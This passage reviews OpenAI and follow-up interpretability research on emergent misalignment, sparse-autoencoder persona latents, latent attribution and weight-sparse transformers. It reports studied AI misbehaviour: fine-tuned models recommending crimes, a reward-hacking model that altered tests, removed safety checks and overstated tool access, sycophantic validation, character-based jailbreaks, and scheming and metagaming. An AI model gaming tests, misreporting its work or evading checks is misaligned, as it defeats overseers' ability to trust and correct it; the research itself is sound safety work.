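where d_i is the latent's decoder column, *m* is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, and *s* is the steering strength. With *s* = 0.4, the added vector is 40% as long as a typical activation. If the two are at right angles, this turns the activation by about 22 degrees, and it does so at every token.

The researchers first steered the model with each of the 1,000 candidate latents at a strength of 0.4. For the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they then tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They needed this limit because steering strongly enough in almost any direction will make a model incoherent. They kept the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly, and only then worked out what each represented by reading the texts that activated it most, having OpenAI's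 o3 model write explanations, and listing the vocabulary tokens that its direction most promotes.

| Latent | Label | Misalignment score of GPT-4o steered with it |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | toxic persona | 57% |
| #89 | sarcastic advice | 43% |
| #31 | sarcasm and satire | 38% |
| #55 | sarcasm in fiction | 23% |
| #340 | "what not to do" | 15% |
| #274 | conflict in fiction | 9% |
| #401 | miscellaneous fiction and narration | 8% |
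| #249 | understatement | 7% |
| #269 | scathing review | 6% |
| #573 | first-person narrative | 6% |

The effect falls off quickly, and the last five latents do little on their own. The ranking also predicts the effect of steering poorly. None of the nine latents that rose more than #10 made the final list, but #573 did. Without steering, the researchers could not have told which of the many changes mattered.

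### The toxic persona

In the base model's training data, latent #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In a separate collection of internet text, OpenAI found it active on wartime transcripts of German airmen joking about an attack on a crowded market square, and on a scheming character in fan fiction. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks and on passages users had flagged as offensive.

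Wang and colleagues tested the label on about 15,000 jailbreak prompts. The latent was more active on prompts that asked the model to play a lawless character than on prompts that used other tricks, such as claiming the request was for historical research. Its peak activation separated character-based jailbreaks from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93 and from harmless prompts with one of 0.96. When they steered GPT-4o with the latent, it answered like a comically evil villain.

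This is much better support for a label than OpenAI offered for any GPT-4 latent in 2024. The evidence comes from different datasets, and steering the latent changes the model's behavior in line with its label.

An experiment with the training loss helps explain why fine-tuning would activate this latent. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measured how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. Its loss fell on all the datasets of wrong answers and rose on almost all the datasets of correct ones. So a model learning to produce bad advice can lower its loss just by becoming more like this character, and it picks up the character's other habits as well.

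The researchers suggest that the same measurement could identify risky datasets before anyone trains on them. The change in loss distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82 on single examples and 0.91 on averages over 6,000 examples (a perfect classifier scores 1).

But a villain persona explains only part of the fine-tuned models' behavior. On a wider set of tests, the models trained on bad advice in math, science, health and car maintenance gave factually wrong answers 61% to 92% of the time. GPT-4o steered with latent #10 did so 0% of the time, although it often recommended crimes. The latent therefore reproduces the surprising side effect of the training, but not the factual errors that the training data taught directly. Steering with the sarcasm latents produced some factual errors, but no single latent matched the behavior of any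 fine-tuned model.

### Early warning

The rise in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones across all nine domains. Its average activation on a single test prompt was usually enough to tell them apart. The result is less impressive given that the researchers had picked the latent partly because it rose in nine of these same models. The behavioral test also separated the models perfectly, since every aligned model scored zero. The result therefore doesn't show that the latent can detect something the behavioral test misses, which it would have to do to be useful as a warning system.

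Two experiments suggest that latent #10 can be used to detect misalignment before it shows up in behavioral tests. In one, Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 answers and varied the share that were incorrect. Latent #10 became substantially more active when only 5% of the answers were bad. At that level, the models trained on insecure code scored 0.0% for misalignment on the behavioral test, and those trained on health advice scored 0.2% at most. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad data for health advice (5.8%) and only at 75% for code (0.7%).

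The result supports using the latent as an early warning of problems in training data more than as a forecast of a model's behavior. Each mixture was a separate, finished training run, so nobody watched the latent rise in a model that later turned malicious. An alarm from the 5% model would have alerted a developer to a real problem in the data, but it would not have been evidence that the model itself was dangerous.

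The other experiment involved reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is graded. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated, for instance by changing the tests the code had to pass. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, yet latent #10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions.

In scenarios where the model could remove safety checks to improve performance, the cheating model did so 46% of the time, compared with 23% for the honest model. When a question required tools it didn't have, it answered confidently 18% of the time, compared with 7% for the honest model. Latent #10 had therefore flagged a model whose faults the main test had missed, but it did not identify those faults. Steering with it did not increase false claims about tools, and the researchers had to repeat the diffing to find latents more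 closely related to the model's behavior, including ones for deception and for descriptions of crimes.

Wang and colleagues proposed building an early-warning system on this basis but did not describe one in use. They also did not set an alarm threshold in advance and count the false alarms it produced on ordinary training runs. A company would need to know that number before relying on such a system.

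### Re-alignment and the assistant persona

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code, which had a misalignment score of 17.7%, and fine-tuned it on secure code in steps of four examples each. The score fell to 4.1% after 10 steps, 0.8% after 20 and 0.1% after 30, and was still 0.1% after 35. The remaining 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5% in 35 steps.

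The repair was incomplete, and some other kinds of bad behavior had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model re-aligned with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one re-aligned with secure code, and its latent #10 stayed above its original level. Unrelated good examples seem mainly to suppress the malicious character, leaving some of the bad habit the model learned in training. This kind of repair requires only clean data and a reason to suspect that the model needs it, so it can be done without an autoencoder.

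Steering can suppress misalignment without further training. Subtracting latent #10's direction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well in the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI acknowledged that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument", because steered answers sometimes become incoherent or stop abruptly.

The other end of the ranking contained a better target. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gave a full account of the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Latent #−1, whose activation fell furthest, is active on explanatory and instructional web pages. In chats, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it activates more strongly than any other latent. Dupré la Tour, who wrote the post, calls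 it the "assistant persona" latent.

Adding latent #−1 back at a strength of 0.4 reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model and kept incoherence below 1%. All the other latents that re-aligned the models made them less coherent. Subtracting latent #−1 from ordinary GPT-4o made it more whimsical and abstract, but not malicious. OpenAI concludes that the toxic and sarcastic latents drive misalignment, while the assistant latents protect against it.

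This is the strongest steering result OpenAI has published, but it doesn't show that restoring good latents generally works better than suppressing bad ones. In an appendix added in August 2025, Wang and colleagues point out that they chose the assistant latents for their ability to re-align misaligned models, and the persona latents for their ability to misalign a normal one. The assistant latents should therefore do better at re-alignment. Their labels are also less convincing as a group. The second latent on the list is most active on obituaries and other sad news, and it isn't clear why a latent associated with grief would stop a model from recommending crimes.

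### How hard the test was

Wang and colleagues wrote that the project was a "positive update" for them on the usefulness of methods like sparse autoencoders. They also gave good reasons for calling it a relatively straightforward case to audit.

The OpenAI researchers knew which misbehavior to look for because Betley and colleagues had already discovered it, supplied prompts that bring it out and shown that a language model could grade it. The researchers used the 44 prompts to help rank the latents and then to help decide which ones mattered. Someone checking a new model for unknown problems would not have those prompts or grades.

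To see how much this helped, the researchers repeated the ranking using only 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. A person who read the labels of the top 100 latents would have seen all four, but would still have had to guess which labels were a cause for concern. Two of the ten latents didn't make the top 1,000, and the researchers didn't try to work out without the test prompts which latents were causing harm.

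The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow. One pass through 6,000 examples takes about 94 steps at a batch size of 64, so a dictionary trained on the base model still fits the fine-tuned model. The full training that turns a base model into a product is much longer and covers many subjects. It may create representations that the dictionary lacks, and a comparison based on a fixed dictionary cannot reveal them. When a model's training data all pushes it in one bad direction, that direction is also likely to be among the largest changes inside it. A small problem mixed in with thousands of harmless changes would be harder to spot.

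A simpler method can produce part of the result without an autoencoder. Wang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting vector made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with autoencoders than with simpler methods, but they don't report a direct comparison. That omission is important given what Kantamneni and colleagues found when they used stronger baselines.

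Unlike a difference between averages, the autoencoder divides the change into parts that researchers can look up in the training data, which is how they connected bad car advice with quotations from villains. They didn't need labeled examples of a toxic persona beforehand, so this is a fair example of the kind of discovery for which defenders recommend autoencoders.

It's less clear how often the problem would arise by accident. The researchers had asked a language model to write all the wrong answers, while real training data contains people's honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code from public repositories, incorrect math solutions and flawed answers to general questions, all written by people.

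These models gave some malicious answers, but only as they became incoherent. Among models that stayed coherent, the misalignment score was below 1% for every dataset. Latent #10 was not very active, and training on flawed data gave only slightly worse results than training on good data. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers in four of the datasets, both incoherence and misalignment fell. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon, in which a model trained on text unlike its own starts to produce garbled and "spicy" responses.

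If the researchers are right, latent #10 stayed inactive because there was no emergent misalignment to detect. But a monitor based on this latent would then cover only one kind of misbehavior. They found another kind in an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trains to answer every request. It scored 7% before any further fine-tuning, and about half of its bad answers recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human data raised the score to as much as three times that level. This behavior was unintended, and the researchers found it by testing the model's answers.

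### Replications in open models

OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's weights, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, but they have found similar latents in smaller models. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a similar project that Arditi and Chen started at Anthropic's fellowship program in May 2025 and dropped when they learned of OpenAI's. They had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice and used their own autoencoders, each with about 131,000 latents, to compare the fine-tuned models with the originals.

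One of the Llama latents was active on DAN prompts that instruct the model to be evil, and steering with it made the model express a wish for a nuclear meltdown. Others were active on emotional manipulation, sarcasm and fictional villains. Removing ten such latents at a single layer significantly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them, and it did not harm coherence. Wang and colleagues had not removed latents in this way, so the experiment adds evidence that the models use these directions to produce misaligned answers.

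Arditi and Chen trained each autoencoder on 500 million activations, or about 3,800 per latent, which is not much more than the 2,400 in the GPT-4 run. So an autoencoder doesn't need 65,000 tokens per latent to find persona latents, at least in small models. The GPT-4 autoencoder may have contained some too, despite its short texts and unfinished training, and perhaps nobody ran the experiment that would have revealed them.

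In Llama, the ten latents also became more active after training on good medical advice. The increase was smaller than after bad advice, but it still surprised the researchers. This result counts against using these latents as an alarm. In GPT-4o, latent #10 had perfectly separated good training from bad, but an alarm based on the Llama latents would need a more carefully chosen threshold.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a larger replication with four open models and existing autoencoders, including Arditi and Chen's. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same domain, to cancel out changes due only to the domain. From the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, they selected about 30 per model whose labels looked relevant. They then steered with these latents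 under the same 10% limit on incoherence.

| Model | Latents selected | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

The best Gemma 3 latent closely resembles OpenAI's latent #10. It activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Steering with it produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did, though responses sometimes included a note that the cruel plans were hypothetical. The misalignment percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's because Vetter and colleagues used eight questions and a different grading scale.

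They also ran a control that OpenAI's paper lacks, steering three of the models with 50 latents chosen at random from the same pool of strongly changed ones. The random latents averaged 0.2% misalignment or less, while those selected by label averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%. This is a partial check of the kind OpenAI lacked in 2024, and it supports the labels, since choosing latents by label made steering much more likely to work. Even so, steering did not work with about four in five of the selected latents.

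The increase in a latent's activation did not predict how well it steered the model, which is consistent with the odd mix of ranks in OpenAI's list. By then OpenAI's researchers had begun to replace the ranking with attribution, as *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes.

Re-alignment also worked on the open models, but less reliably. Strengthening a latent for the assistant's role reduced misalignment in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice from 23% to 1.7%, much as latent #−1 had done in GPT-4o. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to re-align. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents best at causing misalignment failed to remove it across all the domains, so a latent that can make a model malicious isn't necessarily responsible when fine-tuning makes it malicious.

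### Where the personas come from

OpenAI's explanation assumes that models learn these characters from ordinary text before fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues looked for such text, but the training data of their four models is not public, so they used a million web pages from an open collection. They ranked the pages by how strongly each one activated each of 23 latents that caused misalignment. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and, for the sarcasm latents, mocking opinion pieces on many subjects.

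They then tested whether training on such pages could itself cause emergent misalignment. They turned the best matches for three latents into question-and-answer pairs, removing web clutter but keeping the human wording. Training on these pairs made the models incoherent but not clearly misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. This agrees with OpenAI's results on human data.

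When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, Gemma 3 reached 10.4% misalignment with less than 10% incoherence. With pairs based on random pages, it reached only 4.0% under the same conditions, so the content of the pages matters. But content alone was not enough, and the experiment doesn't show whether the other necessary factor was the direct-reply format or something about how language models write. Testing human-written replies with the same content would help to settle this.

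The experiment also can't show that pages like these gave the models their personas, because a page can activate a latent without having helped to create it. To test that, researchers would have to add or remove such pages during pretraining and see whether the latents change, which Vetter and colleagues did not have the compute to do.

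## Latent attribution and weight-sparse models

In the persona experiments, OpenAI's researchers steered the model only with the 1,000 latents whose activation had changed most, so they would have missed any latent that changed little but strongly affected the answers. The method also required both the misbehaving model and a closely related one that did not misbehave. In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing published an alternative called latent attribution. It ranks latents by their estimated effect on particular answers, and the ranking needs only the misbehaving model.

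A month earlier, the same team had published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a more radical response to the limits of sparse autoencoders. They trained new language models with almost all of their weights fixed at zero, hoping that people could follow the computations directly. Researchers can trace how some features in these models lead to others, a problem OpenAI's 2024 work had left open, but the models are far weaker than GPT-4.

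### Estimating the effect of removing a latent

Researchers could test whether a latent contributed to a model's harmful answer by removing the latent's direction from the activations, running the model again and checking whether the answer becomes less likely. The team typically uses autoencoders with 2 million latents, so testing them all would take 2 million runs for a single answer.

Attribution replaces those runs with a calculation. Let a be the activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the latent's decoder column, which has length one. The amount of a that lies along d is a · d. Removing the latent means resetting that amount to its average value, ā · d, which gives a new activation vector:

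a′ = a − ((a − ā) · d) d

Now let L be the model's loss on the answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely, and let g be the gradient of L with respect to a. For a small change in the activation, the loss changes by about g · (a′ − a). Substituting the expression for a′ gives the attribution score:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

A positive δ means removing the latent would make the answer less likely, so the latent helped produce it. The first factor measures how strongly the direction affects the answer, and the second measures how far the latent's activation is from its average. A latent that could have a large effect but is at its average level scores zero. Ranking by the gradient alone would select latents that could produce the answer, including many that played no part in it.

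For example, if a = (3, 2), ā = (1, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then a − ā is (2, 1), and its component along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If g = (−0.10, −0.05), then g · d = −0.10 and δ = 0.2. Removing the latent would raise the loss by about 0.2, which would multiply the answer's probability by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

Some latents support any fluent answer, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare two answers to the same prompt, one with the bad behavior and one without it. If the gradient for the good answer is (0.05, 0.025), the latent's δ for that answer is −0.1, so removing the latent would make the good answer more likely. The latent's score for the behavior is the difference between the two δ values, 0.3. They average this score over all tokens in the prompt and many pairs of answers.

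The estimate can be badly wrong because it uses the slope only at the current activation. Suppose the probability of an answer is σ(x), where x is the amount of a direction in the activation, and that x is 6 here and 0 on average. The probability is then 99.8% and the curve is almost flat, so δ is only 0.015. Removing the direction would lower the probability to 50% and raise the loss by 0.69, over 45 times the estimate. Attribution can therefore miss an important latent when the model assigns its answer a probability close to 100%. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, reduces the error but takes more computation, and the researchers used the simple version instead.

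The formula also leaves out the encoder, so two latents with nearly the same decoder column get nearly the same score, even if only one was active. Steering uses only the decoder column too, so it can't show which latent was responsible.

### Two case studies and one latent

The first test used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs of answers. They took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. Many of these had directions close to those of words in the model's vocabulary such as "murdering" for the second latent, "fraudulent" for the fourth and "satan" for the fourteenth.

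The second test used a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, which the researchers call undesirable validation. They collected 148 pairs.

In both cases, they checked the ranking by steering. They subtracted each latent from the misbehaving model, added it to a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. The top 100 latents by attribution included more that changed the behavior, and had a larger average effect, than the top 100 by change in activation.

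The researchers were not surprised by this, since only attribution selects latents for their effect on the answers. They expect the activation ranking to do even worse on models that have learned many different things in fine-tuning, because most of the internal changes will be unrelated to the misbehavior. If so, attribution would help with the hard cases left out of the persona work, but neither case study tests this.

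The activation ranking is also a fairly weak baseline. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report a comparison with Soligo and colleagues' simpler method, which could use the same 35 pairs of good and bad answers and needs no autoencoder. Latent attribution also requires someone to notice the bad behavior and sort the answers first, so it is more useful for debugging a known problem than for finding an unknown one.

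The same latent came first in both rankings. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent from either top 100. Its direction is close to those of words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced inflammatory and often violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

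Oddly, one direction makes a model both more malicious and more inclined to agree with people. Perhaps it makes any answer more extreme, so hostile answers become threats and friendly ones become uncritical praise. But the link between the two behaviors can't be just a side effect of steering, because the attribution scores came from answers the models gave without steering.

The latent also shows how misleading a label can be. On web text, it is most active in long arguments about policy and ideology, so someone reading only those passages might have labeled it "political commentary."

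### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron reads from every entry of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few entries. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections, so training should favor keeping it in one place.

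The models resemble GPT-2, and most have 8 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. They were trained only on Python code written by base versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. About 10 billion tokens of this code were especially simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code.

After each optimizer update, the researchers keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. This applies the TopK rule to weights instead of latents. Training still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a later update can make one large enough to be kept.

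Training starts with a dense model and usually reaches the final sparsity halfway through, much as Makhzani and Frey gradually lowered *k* in their autoencoders. Dead units are a problem here too, and many neurons died even though the researchers generally guaranteed each one at least four nonzero weights.

They also limited the activations, usually keeping one in four at each point in the network. That is a much looser limit than in an autoencoder that uses 32 of its 16 million latents.

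### Finding the circuit for a task

To test whether people could understand these models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, which they call a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, such as individual neurons or attention-head channels, and edges, the nonzero weights between them.

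The search gives every node an adjustable number and keeps the node only if that number is positive. Training lowers a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes kept. The researchers freeze each removed node at its average activation over the training data. They normally accept the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

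One task is to close a Python string with the right quotation mark. The closing mark must match the opening one, single or double, so the model has to retrieve the type of the opening mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full.

First, two neurons early in the model read the opening quotation mark and write two signals to the residual stream. One signal is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

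A later attention head then carries the second signal to the end of the string. An attention head multiplies a number from the current token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key. It converts the products into weights that add up to one and uses them to average a third number from each earlier token, the value. Most heads use many queries, keys and values, but this circuit needs only one of each per token. Here the query is roughly constant, the key is the quote detector and the value is the quote type.

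As an invented example, suppose the product is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of e^8 / (e^8 + 10), or 0.997. If the value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs 0.997 for a double quote and −0.997 for a single quote. The last step turns a positive output into a higher score for the closing double quote and a negative output into a higher score for the closing single quote.

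The circuit still performs its task when the researchers remove the rest of the model. Across the tasks, removing only the circuits badly damages performance. Together, the two tests are much stronger evidence than a plausible label on a latent, because they show that the parts in the explanation produce the behavior.

The explanation is slightly less accurate outside the task. Replacing the query with a constant across all the training data raised the loss about 18% as much as removing the head's output did. So the query varies slightly on other code, but treating it as constant is a reasonable simplification.

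### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens, and a later head detects a nested list when the average is high enough.

The model counts open brackets by taking an average over the tokens, which falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers could predict when it would fail. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The researchers predicted that the model would therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment would make it close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that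 they count in a similar way.

This is the most convincing result in the paper. Researchers can invent an explanation for almost any behavior they have already seen, but a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict new mistakes.

Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each:

| Task | Parts in the explanation | Edges connecting them to the model | Researchers' judgment |
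|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right quotation mark | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Confident |
| Close a flat or nested list | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out | Reasonably confident |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 | Partial explanation |

They chose these three because they looked simple, so the other circuits are probably harder to explain. They also thought they might be able to find the quotation circuit by following its connections, without using a task to locate it, but were less hopeful about the other two. This is a serious limit for safety work, where researchers want to find computations that nobody thought to test for.

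Across all the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. But small circuits can still be hard to understand. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

Freezing the removed nodes at their averages is also a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which replaces them with the values they take on other text. If a node is irrelevant, substituting any of those values should not change the model's behavior. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

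Later work used the sparse models OpenAI had released to study individual weights, not just selected circuits. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated system in which a language model writes a short explanation of when a single weight matters, then tests that explanation on new data. The system could explain 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) identifies OpenAI's Python model as one of the sparse models and Pythia-70M as one of the dense ones.

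These results support the idea that sparse training makes weights easier to understand, but the system left at least 65% of the nonzero weights unexplained, even in models designed for that purpose. These percentages understate how easy the sparse models are to understand, because they exclude the zero weights, which need no explanation.

### The cost of sparse weights

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. GPUs are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they handle scattered zeros inefficiently. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for dense multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models will never match the efficiency of dense ones.

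Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers could not get far beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. More training tokens improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

The team does not expect to build frontier models this way. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao says the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. He told MIT Technology Review that this might be possible "within a few years" (quoted by the blogger mishka_discord, 2025). Grigsby, who was also interviewed for the article, doubted that the technique would scale to larger models with more varied tasks.

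If the compute penalty stayed the same at that scale, training a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would take roughly 2,000 to 20,000 times as much compute as the estimate for the GPT-4 autoencoder. OpenAI is unlikely to use that much compute on a model as weak as GPT-3, so the plan depends on making sparse training much more efficient.

### Bridges to dense models

A less compute-intensive approach is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The sparse model's weights connect each layer's latents to the next layer's, and an ordinary autoencoder lacks these connections.

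Training makes the translations as accurate as possible. It also runs inputs partway through one model and the rest of the way through the other, adjusting the sparse model and the bridges until the resulting predictions match the dense model's.

The researchers tested this on a dense model with four layers. They gave it a string that opened with a double quote, changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model to the value for a single quote, and translated the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon also worked, but had a weaker effect.

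This shows that the bridge connects a signal in the sparse model to something the dense model uses, though the dense model may compute its answer by different steps. The experiment covers only two tasks, with signals the researchers picked by hand, and they call the results preliminary.

The two kinds of model tend to predict the same tokens poorly, which is weak evidence that they behave alike. According to a listener's notes on Gao's talk, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the correlation between their losses on individual tokens is 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random seeds. But models could predict the same tokens poorly for different reasons, so the correlation is little evidence about their circuits.

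Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridge for only a narrow part of a frontier model's behavior, such as deception or refusal. If this worked, it would take much less effort than explaining the whole model.

### Why Gao began building new models

The notes on Gao's talk give the most direct account of why he moved on from autoencoders. An autoencoder can show which features are active in one layer, but not how they lead to the features in the next. Anthropic had tried to solve this problem with transcoders, which predict a layer's output instead of reproducing existing activations, but the transcoders' errors build up from layer to layer.

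Gao also objected that the connections between latents in different layers are still dense, although he would expect real concepts to have only a few connections. Making the autoencoder larger doesn't solve this. Allowing more active latents eventually defeats the purpose of a sparse code, and adding more latents splits features into fragments that don't make sense. Setting most of the weights to zero makes the connections themselves sparse.

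Someone else wrote these notes, but they are consistent with the paper, in which Gao and colleagues criticize earlier methods because they hide complex computations that researchers only partly understand. Gao was already interested in sparse circuits when he worked on the GPT-4 autoencoder, so his change of direction has a scientific explanation that doesn't depend on the Superalignment team's breakup.

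Gao defends the aim of understanding neural networks completely in his late 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that behavior alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming, or pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals. He also expects understanding to carry over better to future AI systems, which may differ greatly from current ones, while methods that work for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

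Gao thinks progress is measurable because current methods are so far from passing the hardest tests. One such test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from explanations, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 small in 2024. He writes that every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise.

One reader replied that complete understanding is probably impossible. A capable model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Even a partial explanation is hard to trust, because some hidden part of the model might invalidate it. When researchers remove one component, others can also compensate for it, which makes experiments harder to interpret. The reader still wanted this kind of research to continue, since it might produce new tools.

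The objection is strong against the goal of fully explaining a frontier model, but weaker against Gao's nearer goals. He thinks better tests could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, a much smaller model than GPT-3, and that researchers would learn from studying it how to build the next one. Even an interpretable GPT-1 would require explaining far more than a few circuits for simple tasks.

### The interpretability team since late 2025

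Gao added that the essay was his personal opinion and didn't necessarily represent the rest of OpenAI's interpretability team. Dan Mossing, who leads the team, has a different preference. In his profile at MATS, a research training program, he is most interested in "simple, practical interpretability approaches" aimed at making models safer. Latent attribution fits that description better than weight-sparse training, but Mossing has co-authored work on both.

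The team was still pursuing both directions in 2026. In a March job posting, *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), OpenAI mentions both using a model's representations to understand its behavior and "engineering models to have more understandable representations". ICML, a major machine learning conference, included *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* in its 2026 program.

The organization around the team kept changing. Refer Me, a job site, lists an interpretability role at OpenAI under the Safety Systems department. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web calls the successor to Superalignment. Later that year, The Next Web reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving as the company merged its safety and research groups. The interpretability team had again lost a senior manager responsible for safety,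 though none of this shows that it lost people or compute.

Jacob Coxon, the third author of the weight-sparse paper, left OpenAI for Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that he warned companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His public complaint was about this race, not about how either company treated interpretability research. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his equity would have vested.

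It is less clear how much the team's methods influence OpenAI's product decisions. When OpenAI announced the weight-sparse models in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), it wrote that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering, was "immediately useful". It described trying to reverse engineer a model's computations as less useful so far, but warned that relying entirely on written reasoning was "brittle".

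A year later, OpenAI still relied on written reasoning for some of its safety evidence. The alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded. Such a test can catch only what the model writes down. Latent attribution could in principle help with reasoning that the model leaves unwritten, but researchers would first need examples of the behavior they wanted to explain.
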